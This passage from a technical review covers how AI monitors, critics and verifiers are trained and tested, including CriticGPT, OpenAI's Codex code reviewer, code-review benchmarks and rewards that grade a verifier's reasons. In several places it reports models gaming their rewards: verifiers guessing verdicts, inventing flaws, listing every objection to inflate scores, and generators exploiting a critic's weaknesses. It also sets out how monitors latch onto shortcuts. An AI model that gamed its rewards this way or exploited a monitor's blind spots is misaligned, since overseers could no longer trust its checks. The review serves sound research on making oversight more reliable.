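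A generator rewarded for fooling one critic will learn to exploit that critic's weaknesses, so it may produce errors that are rare in ordinary work. Those errors may be more useful as practice for a monitor facing a deceptive model. Recchia and colleagues concede that the flaws in their own examples may differ from those of deceptive models, and suggest using this kind of adversarial training to create future datasets.

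### Marks of insertion

A monitor trained on inserted errors can learn to recognise the insertion instead of the flaw. Suppose a model inserts one wrong sentence into each of 500 proofs written by people and leaves another 500 unchanged. A monitor could score well by picking out the sentence whose style differs from the rest. It would then fail on natural errors, where the same author wrote the wrong step and the steps around it.

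If the inserter tends to add words, a monitor can use length to spot inserted errors. A local edit may also leave the rest of the text inconsistent. If a solution says that *x* = 5 and then that 2*x* = 10, changing only the first line to *x* = 6 creates a contradiction. A solver who believed that *x* = 6 would have written 2*x* = 12. A monitor that learned to look for contradictions would therefore miss the solver's natural error, even though it would catch the inserted one.

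The datasets of Recchia and colleagues may contain such clues. In Python650, GPT-4 processed every flawed program, while humans wrote the correct ones without it. GPT-4 drafted both the flawed and the correct solutions for GPQA Diamond Plus, but experts changed 83 per cent of the flawed drafts and revised or rewrote only 24 per cent of the correct ones they approved. A monitor trained on these solutions might learn to treat signs of human editing as evidence of a flaw.

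A developer can test for such marks by training a simple classifier to tell edited answers from unedited ones, using only features that should not reveal whether an answer is right, such as length, punctuation and common words. If half the answers are edited, guessing would be right about half the time, so a classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time on new examples is using a shortcut that a monitor could also learn. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends comparing any detector of false statements with naive classifiers of this kind.

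A large language model is a poor classifier for testing whether editing leaves detectable traces, since it might recognise edited answers by noticing the error. The developer can avoid this problem by having the inserter make harmless edits to some sound answers, then training the classifier only on edited and unedited sound answers. The harmlessly edited answers can also serve as the sound half of the dataset, so that editing no longer predicts a flaw.

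Pairing a flawed answer with a sound answer to the same question removes a different clue, because the question's topic and difficulty can't predict the label. Modified TheoremQA, GPQA Diamond Plus and AutoMonitor-Bench all have such pairs. Python650 doesn't, so a monitor could learn that certain kinds of problem tend to come with a bug. Pairing doesn't remove marks of editing, because the flawed answer is still the edited one. Both answers must also be in the training data or both in the test data. Otherwise, a monitor could learn the correct solution in training and recognise the flawed one in the test by comparison.

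Holding out material of several kinds exposes further shortcuts:

- Held-out questions show whether the monitor has memorised answers.
- Held-out domains show whether it has learned something that applies only to one subject. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that detectors trained in one domain did not generalise to others.
- Held-out source models show whether it depends on one model's style. Lin, Yao and colleagues tested detectors on errors from inserting models that were absent from the training data. Passing this test would not rule out a style that many language models share.

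Some types of fault also need to be kept out of the training data and used only for testing. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on examples of insecure code, which are easy to produce. Its miss rate on insecure code fell from 59 per cent to zero, but its miss rate on code that exploited loopholes in the task, which was not in the training data, rose from 49 to 86 per cent.

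Before training, the monitor flagged 51 per cent of the bad unfamiliar code and 35 per cent of the good. Afterwards it flagged 14 and 6 per cent, so its false alarm rate fell as its miss rate rose. It had mostly stopped flagging code without the faults it had learned, so the higher miss rate doesn't show that it had become worse at telling good code from bad.

### Contamination

A monitor may also do well because it saw the test material in training. Most datasets of flaws draw on public sources, and language models learn from large amounts of public text. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) searched a public corpus of training code for known pairs of bugs and fixes. For 14 per cent of the pairs, the corpus contained only the fix, and for 7 per cent, only the bug. Models that had seen a bug were much more likely to reproduce it. The study tested models that write code, but monitors could be affected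 similarly. A monitor that has seen only the fix may spot the bug more easily, while one that has seen only the bug may treat the faulty code as normal.

Memorization is an especially large risk with inserted errors, because the unaltered original is often public while the altered version is new. The correct programs in Python650 come from CodeNet, a benchmark from 2021, and the reviews in HalluPeer come from OpenReview, a public website. A monitor that had memorized a review could notice a changed number without consulting the paper. Developers can check for this by withholding the paper. If the monitor still catches an error that should require the paper to detect, it must be relying on memory or on signs that the text was altered.

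A safer test set uses material written after the monitor's training data ends, or material that the builders keep private. Comparing a monitor's scores on older and newer items can also reveal contamination, provided the items are equally hard. Once a dataset is published, it can contaminate the training data of later models. Tricky² and the scripts that produced it are public, so future monitors may well have seen its bugs.

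### From inserted errors to natural ones

Experiments that train models on inserted errors and test them on natural ones have had conflicting results. The clearest failure comes from Wu and colleagues, who tried to teach three small models to notice their own mistakes in multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. They replaced a correct step with a wrong one, followed it with a statement that this was a mistake, and then gave the correct step. The models learned to produce the statement and the correct step, but not the mistake. For three of the six combinations of model and task, the table shows how often the trained model recognised an error.

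| Model and task | Inserted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The inserted errors were the same kind of mistake that the models make naturally. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues took 100 natural errors from each model and drew 10,000 inserted errors for the same step. Between 95 and 99 per cent of the natural errors exactly matched one of the inserted errors. The researchers conclude that context matters. They placed their errors at random, whereas a model makes a particular mistake where the context makes that mistake likely.

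Another explanation is that the models were prone to making the same errors they were checking. The natural errors came from a version of the same model trained on the same task. When Qwen2.5 failed to correct a multiplication error, it repeated the original mistake in a quarter of cases. If this explanation is right, a different model might catch many of the same errors after the same training. Wu and colleagues did not test a separate monitor, and their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

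HalluPeer provides the strongest evidence that training on inserted errors can transfer to real ones. A detector trained only on its inserted errors found all of the genuine errors that experts had identified in real reviews. If the detector had learned only the style of the model that inserted the errors, it would probably have missed mistakes that reviewers made themselves. The result is weaker if there were only a few genuine errors, since a fairly good detector could catch them all by luck, or if the detector also flagged many sound reviews.

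Chen and colleagues also report that their critic improved on natural errors, with its accuracy on ProcessBench rising from 70.8 to 77.7 per cent during training. But they had trained the critic on about 21,800 critiques that agreed with human labels in PRM800K, a dataset of natural errors, before training it against the generator. The result suggests that inserted errors can supplement natural ones in training, but it does not show that they can replace them.

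Sonwane and colleagues compared deliberate and unintended bugs directly, although they trained models to repair bugs, not to detect them. Their model of 32 billion parameters solved 49.9 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified after training on existing datasets. A further 1,200 or so examples had these effects:

| Additional training examples | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
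| Deliberate bugs | 49.9% |
| Bugs from human code changes | 50.7% |
| Unintended bugs | 51.9% |

Sonwane and colleagues say unintended bugs helped more because they resemble human ones. But bugs from human code changes helped less, so the unintended bugs' greater difficulty may matter more than their resemblance to human ones. The gain was also only about ten problems out of 500. When the researchers repeated the training with a 14-billion-parameter model, adding the unintended bugs lowered its score from 41.1 to 40.4 per cent.

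## Training critics on errors that people insert

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, largely on bugs that people had deliberately inserted into code. They tested it on both inserted bugs and bugs that ChatGPT had introduced on its own. Given a programming question and an answer in Python, CriticGPT quotes the passages it identifies as faulty and comments on each. OpenAI published this work in June 2024 and has since built a reviewer that handles much larger programs.

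### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

The training data started as answers that ChatGPT had written to real programming questions. For the data with inserted bugs, the procedure had five steps:

1. A contractor edits an answer to insert a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug as though they had found it while reviewing the code.
3. The contractor runs an existing critic on the altered code. The critic should miss the bug in at least one of three attempts.
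4. The contractor rates and ranks four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth is the contractor's own description.
5. OpenAI trains a reward model on these rankings and then trains the critic against it, as in ordinary RLHF.

In one example, the question asks for a function that makes a list of *n* lists. ChatGPT's answer was correct:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
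```

The contractor changed one line:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

For *n* = 3, both versions return `[[], [], []]`, so a quick test shows no difference. But the list returned by the altered version contains three references to the same inner list. If the program then adds 5 to the first inner list, the original result becomes `[[5], [], []]` and the altered one becomes `[[5], [5], [5]]`.

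The check in step 3 made the bugs noticeably harder to find, although OpenAI did not enforce it strictly. It also let through some bugs that the critic could usually catch. A critic that catches a bug 80 per cent of the time has about a 50 per cent chance of missing it at least once in three independent attempts. OpenAI updated the critic twice during data collection, so contractors later had to fool an early version of CriticGPT instead of ChatGPT.

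McAleese and colleagues say that the large majority of the training data came from this procedure, but the total and average lengths they publish imply about 7,300 altered answers and 5,700 unaltered ones. To check whether the edits left obvious traces, they trained classifiers to tell altered from unaltered code. Small models did this poorly, which suggests that CriticGPT could not have relied on a simple clue such as length.

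### Why a known bug makes critiques easier to rate

Suppose a rater sees two critiques of the altered `n_lists` function. One says that all the lists are the same object, and the other says that the function crashes if *n* is negative. A rater who doesn't know about the bug has to investigate both claims, and then look for problems that neither critique mentions. The contractor who inserted the bug knows immediately that the first critique found it. (The second claim is false, since Python returns an empty list.)

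Raters agree less when the code has no known bug, and they may reward a critique for its style or accept an obscure claim that they can't check. Many unaltered answers also contain no serious bug, so the critic learns little about finding one from critiquing them. Existing collections of bugs would solve that problem, but their code may not resemble what ChatGPT writes.

To test whether the inserted bugs mattered, McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on comparisons involving unaltered code. These critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that disagreement among raters made the reward model less accurate. GPT-4 scored the results instead of people, and the paper gives no figures for this experiment. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of knowing where the bug is from the benefit of having more buggy code to train on.

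### Searching for a more complete critique

A critic that reports more problems can catch more bugs, but more of its reports will be trivial or false. In one example, a function was supposed to open only files inside the directory `/safedir`. It checked only that the file's path began with those characters, so it would also have opened files in `/safedir2`. CriticGPT caught this security flaw. It also flagged that the function opened files only for reading, although the task did not require anything more.

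McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search procedure that runs after training. It forces the critic to start a critique by quoting a passage from the code, and generates four versions. The reward model picks the best two, and the critic has to add another quoted passage and comment to each, again in four versions. After four rounds, this has produced 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. The procedure then chooses the one with the highest value of

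*reward score* + *w* × *number of quoted passages*,

where *w* is a weight that the developer sets. Suppose one critique has a reward score of 2.0 and quotes two passages, while another has a score of 1.4 and quotes five. With *w* = 0.1, the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the short critique wins. With *w* = 0.3, they are 2.6 and 2.9, so the long one wins.

The researchers tried four weights, which produced critiques with an average of two to five quoted passages, and used the weight that averaged four for their main results. They don't know which weight would be best for training ChatGPT, because testing each one would require a separate round of data collection and training.

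### Results on inserted and natural bugs

People preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by contractors more than 80 per cent of the time on inserted bugs and 62.8 per cent of the time on natural bugs. On natural bugs, they also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 62.7 per cent of the time. The paper's abstract rounds the figure for contractors on natural bugs to 63 per cent, and OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* (2024), rounds the figure for ChatGPT to the same number.

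CriticGPT's lead over people was smaller on natural bugs than on inserted ones, but this doesn't by itself show that its training failed to transfer. A human rater had already noticed each natural bug in the test, so these bugs were easier for people to find. The natural bugs were also less severe on average.

There is more direct evidence that training on inserted bugs narrowed what the critic looked for. Before the search step was added, CriticGPT learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On natural bugs, its critiques could be less complete than ordinary ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues attribute this partly to CriticGPT's greater caution and partly to ChatGPT having been trained with more computing power. When they compared CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT trained with similar resources, CriticGPT found more of the natural bugs and made fewer false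 claims. The training therefore transferred to natural bugs, but less well to the types that contractors seldom inserted.

A second experiment used answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. CriticGPT criticised a large sample of them. Whenever it claimed to have found a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, the contractor agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6 per cent got a similarly low rating.

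The 24 per cent covers only answers that CriticGPT had challenged, whereas the 6 per cent seems to cover "flawless" answers in general, so these figures don't show that critiques helped people find four times as many problems. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 answers have a serious problem that a second contractor would notice unaided, and that CriticGPT challenges 250 answers, including all 60. Contractors would then find a serious problem in 24 per cent of the challenged answers even if the critiques didn't help them find any. Some contractors may also have accepted false criticisms. The experiment does show that CriticGPT could direct people to answers worth rechecking, including answers of a kind it had not been trained to criticise.

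In the experiment on competition problems, which were harder, critiques did not significantly help contractors pick the correct program. The researchers had generated many attempts to find wrong programs that could fool people, but the critic got only one chance to criticise each program. They suspect this imbalance caused the failure. They also used an early critic without the search procedure, so the final version of CriticGPT might have done better.

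### People working with CriticGPT

In some tests, contractors edited critiques that CriticGPT had written. They often deleted comments or left them unchanged, and less often reworded them or added their own.

Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote critiques that were more complete than those of contractors working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. Their critiques contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those of contractors working alone. The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing some of CriticGPT's bad comments.

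On natural bugs, raters preferred critiques that contractors wrote with CriticGPT to those of unaided contractors 60.4 per cent of the time. CriticGPT alone did about as well against unaided contractors, at 62.8 per cent, so human editing did not make its critiques more popular. The editing could still be worth paying for if a false claim would do harm. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes gave wrong labels after reading about a bug that the model had invented.

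McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better ratings and so to a better ChatGPT, but they did not test this. They point out that a critic may remove some human biases while adding consistent biases of its own, which a model could learn to exploit.

### A reviewer for whole programs

The altered answers in CriticGPT's training data averaged about 400 tokens, and the critic could not open other files. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread over many lines. Programmers usually work on much larger programs, and other people review their proposed changes, called pull requests, before merging them.

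Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the code reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They say CriticGPT influenced their methods but was not suitable for deployment. The new reviewer can search the whole repository and run code. When they gave GPT-5 these abilities, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further. They do not say whether this training used inserted bugs.

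They chose to let the reviewer miss some bugs in order to avoid false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if this quantity is positive:

*P*(correct) × *cost saved* − *cost of checking* − *P*(incorrect) × *cost of a false alarm*

Suppose that fixing a bug early saves an hour, checking the comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. The reviewer should then comment if it is at least 23 per cent sure. If fixing the bug early saves ten hours, 2.5 per cent is enough. If fixing a typo early saves only five minutes, even a correct comment is not worth making, because checking it takes ten. The formula justifies silence about small faults, but it can justify reporting a very uncertain suspicion about a dangerous one. OpenAI lets teams change the balance through written instructions to the reviewer.

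Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from a verifier that checks code during a model's training than from a deployed reviewer, because nobody has to read them. The verifier can therefore be tuned to catch as many mistakes as possible. It can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to infer what the programmer intended. Trębacz and colleagues recommend building the two separately. If one model did both jobs, the code-writing model might learn to pass its checks by writing overly cautious or stylised code, which would make later review harder.

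By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and over 80 per cent of the reactions to its comments were positive. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7 per cent of comments. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight in production, but this reviewer seems to be at least a partial exception.

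The deployment figures measure how programmers react to comments, so they provide little information about the bugs that the reviewer misses. Programmers may also change code to satisfy a comment that is wrong. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged pull requests later needed bug fixes, but they give no numbers. They warn that teams may start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety.

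Codex also reviews code that it wrote with the same underlying model. It commented on 36 per cent of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46 per cent of those comments led to a change, compared with 53 per cent of its comments on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on its own model's code. But when they tested it on previously confirmed bugs with varying amounts of computing power, it consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human code. An earlier review model had found those bugs, so the test does not cover bugs that both models overlook.

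### How programmers respond to automated reviews

Independent studies have found that programmers respond less favourably to other reviewers. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial tool, in 239 open-source projects. Of the 31,073 comments that drew a reply, programmers accepted 36.4 per cent and rejected 56.3 per cent, and the other 7.3 per cent started a discussion. Programmers rejected 35.8 per cent of the comments about how the code functioned, and 25.1 per cent of those about how easy it would be to maintain, because the comments were invalid (for example, the problem did not exist).

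The 36.4 per cent is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 52.7 per cent. CodeRabbit made about 333,000 comments in these projects, and the study leaves out the nine in ten that got no reply. Programmers may have fixed some of those problems without replying and ignored others. The data also end in September 2025, and acceptance had been rising.

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied pull requests written by AI agents. Programmers merged 45.2 per cent of those reviewed only by bots and 68.4 per cent of those reviewed only by people. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that noisy comments contributed to the difference, because in 60 per cent of the abandoned pull requests that only bots had reviewed, fewer than about a third of the comments raised an important issue. But they did not measure the comments on merged pull requests, which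 may have been just as noisy. People may also have ignored pull requests that did not interest them, leaving only bots to comment.

*On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima and Bangash, 2026) found that pull requests with more bot comments took longer to resolve and had comments that were less relevant on average. This finding has a similar difficulty, because a large or badly written change could cause both.

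### How many bugs automated reviewers catch

Measuring missed bugs requires code whose bugs are already known. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, took 234 problems that human reviewers had raised in 184 pull requests and wrote a test for each. They then had a coding agent revise the program using each review tool's comments, and ran the tests on the result. Behavioural tests run the code, and structural tests check its text for a particular change.

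| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | Behavioural tests passed | Structural tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 16.1% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1% | 19.8% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 31.0% | 23.4% |
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 30.7% |

Claude Code passed the most tests overall (32.1 per cent) and Codex passed the fewest (20.1 per cent). But Codex did as well as Claude Code on the behavioural tests, with a quarter as many comments. This fits OpenAI's decision to report only important problems, although there were only 42 behavioural tests.

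The structural tests are stricter because they may require the human reviewer's own solution. In one case, a reviewer wanted to replace a field limited to 200 characters with one that had no limit. Claude Code noticed the same problem but suggested a higher limit, so the revised program failed the test. The researchers checked 92 comments by hand and judged 84 per cent useful, so the low pass rates don't mean that most of the comments were bad.

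A code-review tool can make useful comments and still miss nearly all the known bugs, so a team that looks only at programmers' reactions could easily choose the wrong tool. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced bugs from SWE-bench Verified to the pull requests that had introduced them. Three judge models rated 78 per cent of the comments by Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but those comments identified only 8.1 per cent of the known bugs. The best systems tested, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about 33 per cent.

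Newer models do much better. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built CRBugBench from 1,000 pull requests in open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging, and programmers found the rest later. Within its first five comments, Claude Opus 5 identified 79.6 per cent of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2 per cent of those they had missed. GPT-5-mini found 33.4 per cent of the missed bugs, close to its result in CR-Bench-v2, which also consists of bugs that reviewers missed. This suggests that the higher scores in CRBugBench come mainly from stronger models and the inclusion of bugs that reviewers had caught.

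Averaged over both groups, the catch rate rose from 47.7 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 71.9 per cent with Opus 5 in July. Much of the increase came from later comments in the list:

| Comments counted | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 36% | 42% |
| First three | 47% | 63% |
| First five | 48% | 72% |
| First ten | 48% | 77% |

Opus 4.6 made about two comments per review, while Opus 5 made about six. Asking an intermediate model, Opus 4.8, for more comments raised the catch rate of its first five comments from 58 to 64 per cent, so part of Opus 5's improvement may come from writing more. Opus 5 still had a higher catch rate. CRBugBench doesn't measure false alarms, so it can't show whether the extra comments would be worth a programmer's time.

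Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 would together catch 82.1 per cent of the bugs. This is the half that human reviewers had already caught plus 64.2 per cent of the other half. Unlike the contractors who used CriticGPT, nobody worked with the model, so the figure leaves out anything people might lose by relying on it or gain by checking its comments. It also leaves out bugs that nobody has found.

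The reviewers' catch rates fell by up to 25.5 per cent on 800 pull requests from private company repositories. Only 22.8 per cent of these bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1 per cent in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project, or what happened when the code ran. Across six leading models, reviewers with access to the repository opened the faulty file in 95.6 per cent of runs and commented on it in 80.2 per cent, but identified the bug in only 56.2 per cent. They could run code but seldom did.

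Some reviewing models also accepted what the programmer had written about the code. In one pull request to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a condition was wrong, but a code comment and the description of the change both described its intended behavior. Every model endorsed the condition. In another case, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

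## Training verifiers to give the right reason

CriticGPT learned from people's rankings of written critiques. Verifiers usually learn from labels that mark each answer as sound or flawed, which are easier to collect than rankings. The developer rewards the verifier whenever its verdict matches the label, so it can earn the reward without finding the flaw. Several groups have tried to fix this by also grading the verifier's explanation.

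### What a verdict-only reward teaches

If half the answers in the training data are flawed, a verifier that guesses will be right half the time. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which covers verifiers that check images, describes a reward for correct verdicts as easy to exploit, because a model can earn it by guessing or by following superficial patterns.

Rewarding only the final answer works better for training a model to solve mathematics problems than for training a verifier. Bad reasoning seldom produces the right number, but it can more easily produce the right verdict because there are only two to choose from. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured this difference. They took models that choose the better of two responses and compared each model's critique with one written by a person. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right response,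 its critique was flawed 26.1 per cent of the time. The figure was 33.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2 per cent for a small model trained for the task. On mathematics problems, right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare.

In one example, a model chose the better of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution because of its structure, and described both as factually correct. The human annotator had chosen the same answer because the other one contained historical errors. Some critiques counted as flawed may have contained good points that the annotator left out, so the percentages of flawed critiques are probably a little high.

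The effect on training is easiest to see in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that Kong and colleagues and several of the other teams used. The verifier writes several analyses of the same answer, and each one earns a reward *R*. GRPO gives each analysis an advantage of (*R* − mean) / σ, using the mean and standard deviation σ of the rewards for all the analyses of that answer. It then makes the verifier more likely to produce analyses with a positive advantage and less likely to produce those with a negative one.

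Suppose a verifier writes four analyses of a flawed proof. The table shows each analysis's advantage under three rules for rewarding a correct rejection that gives a wrong reason.

| Analysis | Full reward | Half reward | No reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the proof for its real error | +1.00 | +1.51 | +1.73 |
| Rejects the proof for an imaginary gap | +1.00 | +0.30 | −0.58 |
| Accepts the proof (two analyses) | −1.00 | −0.90 | −0.58 |

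A verdict-only reward gives full marks to a correct verdict with a wrong reason, so training encourages reporting the imaginary gap as strongly as finding the real error. If all four analyses had rejected the proof but only one had found the error, they would all have received the same reward and the verifier would have learned nothing. Under the half-reward rule, the three with wrong reasons would have scored below the group's average, and training would have discouraged them.

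Training a model only on its verdicts can even make its reasons worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose between two responses, changing only the reward, and measured what share of human annotators' reasons each model reproduced. The untrained model reproduced 25.1 per cent, the model rewarded for verdicts 21.1 per cent, and the model rewarded for both verdicts and reasons 37.2 per cent. Verdicts improved almost equally under the two rewards during training, so a developer who tracked only verdicts would have missed the decline.

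The share of the verdict-only model's reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other also rose, from 17.8 to 62.0 per cent. Wang, Liu and colleagues infer that the model dropped laborious checks because relying on easier cues earned nearly the same reward.

### How a reward for reasons works

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Experts examine each answer in the training data and record whether it is sound, where it fails and why.
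2. The verifier reads an answer without seeing the expert's record, and writes an analysis and a verdict.
3. A meta-verifier compares the analysis with the expert's record and grades it.
4. The reward combines this grade with the correctness of the verdict, and the training algorithm adjusts the verifier.

The reward still has to depend on the verdict as well as the reasons. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. They therefore multiplied the verdict score by the reason score, so a right verdict scores zero if none of its reasons match. Kong and colleagues give such a verdict half the maximum reward. Wang, Wang and colleagues give 1 for a right verdict and add up to 1 for a good critique, so a verdict that is right by luck still gets at least half the maximum.

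The choice also affects what a verifier should do when it suspects an error but can't find it. Suppose the proof has probability *p* of being flawed. Under Kong and colleagues' marking scheme, accepting it earns 1 − *p* on average, and rejecting it for a wrong reason earns 0.5*p*, so accepting scores higher unless *p* is above two thirds. If a wrong reason earned nothing, accepting would score higher however suspicious the proof looked. This could suppress useful warnings, since Saunders and colleagues found that models were better at detecting flawed answers than at describing the flaws. A developer who only wants to filter out bad answers therefore has a reason to give some credit for correct rejections that don't identify the error.

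A verifier can also exploit the way the meta-verifier measures agreement. If the reward depends only on how many of the expert's points appear in the analysis, the verifier can raise it by listing every possible objection. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that verifiers tended to exploit this measure in training, so they used F1 instead, which also penalises extra objections. Wang, Liu and colleagues allow each of the model's reasons to match only one human reason, so a single vague complaint can't count as a match for several human reasons. Their reward is also higher when the matching reasons come first.

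Some rewards do not use written explanations. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier to label every step of a proof, with 70 per cent of the reward for the labels and 30 per cent for the verdict. For a flawed proof, the label score is the share of correct steps labelled correct multiplied by the share of wrong steps labelled wrong, so a verifier that gives every step the same label scores 0 for its labels. A verifier that finds one of two wrong steps, raises no false alarms and gives the right verdict earns 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. *OmniVerifier-M1* has the verifier draw a box around the fault in an image.

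A simple rule can check a label or a box, so there is no second model to fool. But these rewards depend only on where the fault is. Under the *LeanPRM* formula, a verifier that marks the right step for the wrong reason gets the full reward.

### The AdvancedMathBench verifier

Kong and colleagues needed a verifier to grade new proofs of the 245 problems in their benchmark. They started with Intern-S2-Preview-35B, which tended to accept flawed proofs, and trained it as follows:

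1. Several models wrote proofs of the benchmark's problems, and revised some of them over several rounds.
2. The researchers kept the proofs on which the untrained verifier's verdicts varied, as they had when selecting proofs for the benchmark.
3. Experts annotated the selected proofs. Together with existing labels from the benchmark, this gave about 2,000 annotations.
4. Most of the selected proofs were flawed, so the researchers had the original models repair some of them, using corrections that the experts had suggested. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 checked the results, and about 1,200 repaired proofs joined the training data as sound examples.
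5. The verifier wrote 16 analyses of each proof, the meta-verifier graded them against the expert's notes, and GRPO adjusted the verifier.

Kong and colleagues tested each change on their 94 held-out proofs. In the table, the reward for reasons replaces the reward for verdicts, and each of the last two rows adds examples to the version above it.

| Version of the verifier | Sound proofs accepted | Catch rate | Balanced F1 |
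|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for verdicts only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| More annotations of hard proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |

Rewarding verdicts made the verifier catch more flawed proofs but also reject more sound ones, so part of the change came from greater strictness. Rewarding reasons raised the catch rate by another 4.8 percentage points, and strictness can't explain that improvement because the verifier accepted sound proofs about as often as before.

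The extra annotations made the verifier stricter again. Most of the added proofs were flawed, so a verifier that leaned towards rejection would usually have been right in training. The repaired proofs corrected this, raising the share of sound proofs accepted by 24.6 points while lowering the catch rate by 2.8 points. A repaired proof is also a hard example of a sound proof, because it may keep most of the flawed proof's argument and wording.

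A verifier could have learned to recognise signs of repair and treat them as evidence that a proof was sound. This would not have helped it much on the 94 test proofs, which came from the original benchmark rather than from the repairs. Wrong labels are a more serious worry, because models rather than experts approved the repairs. If one repaired proof in five was still flawed, and GPT-5.5 judged them as accurately as it judged the full benchmark, about 8 per cent of the proofs it passed would be flawed. The second model's check should lower that figure, but only by catching errors that GPT-5.5 missed.

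The trained verifier also did better than much stronger general models on the same 94 proofs, even before Kong and colleagues combined eight passes. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting caught 80.0 per cent of the flawed proofs but accepted only 63.2 per cent of the sound ones, for a balanced F1 of 70.6. Some of the trained verifier's advantage may come from learning how much detail these experts expected. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.5 rejected sound proofs almost always because it was too strict, and training on expert labels can directly correct that. The trained verifier's prompt also includes a reference solution, and it is unclear whether GPT-5.5 had one in this comparison.

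The test set has only about 60 flawed proofs, so the 4.8-point gain from rewarding reasons amounts to about three proofs and could be due to chance. The gain from the repaired proofs amounts to about eight of the 34 sound proofs, which is less likely to be due to chance.

The 94 test proofs were new to the verifier, but it may have trained on other proofs of the same problems. All its training proofs addressed the benchmark's problems, and at least some of those problems also appear in the collection that supplied the test proofs. The verifier could therefore have learned where proofs of a particular theorem usually go wrong. That would help it grade more proofs of the same theorem, which was its purpose, but not proofs of an unfamiliar one. The comparison also scored only verdicts, so it provides no direct evidence that the verifier's reasons improved.

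### DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, evaluated the reasons their verifier gave for its scores. The verifier, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists any problems it finds in a proof and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs.

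At first, they rewarded the verifier by 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s*′ is its score and *s* the expert's, provided that its answer had the required format. They recognised that a verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the problems it listed. Experts therefore graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier to predict those grades. The new reward was

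*R* = *R*<sub>format</sub> × *R*<sub>score</sub> × *R*<sub>meta</sub>,

where *R*<sub>meta</sub> is the meta-verifier's grade. A verifier that gives a fatally flawed proof 0 because of an invented error now earns nothing if the meta-verifier notices.

With this reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores were as accurate as before. Kong and colleagues, by contrast, saw a small improvement in the verdicts. But the quality figures came from the meta-verifier, and training had rewarded the verifier for analyses that the meta-verifier rated highly, so some rise was to be expected. Only a fresh set of expert grades could show how much the analyses had improved.

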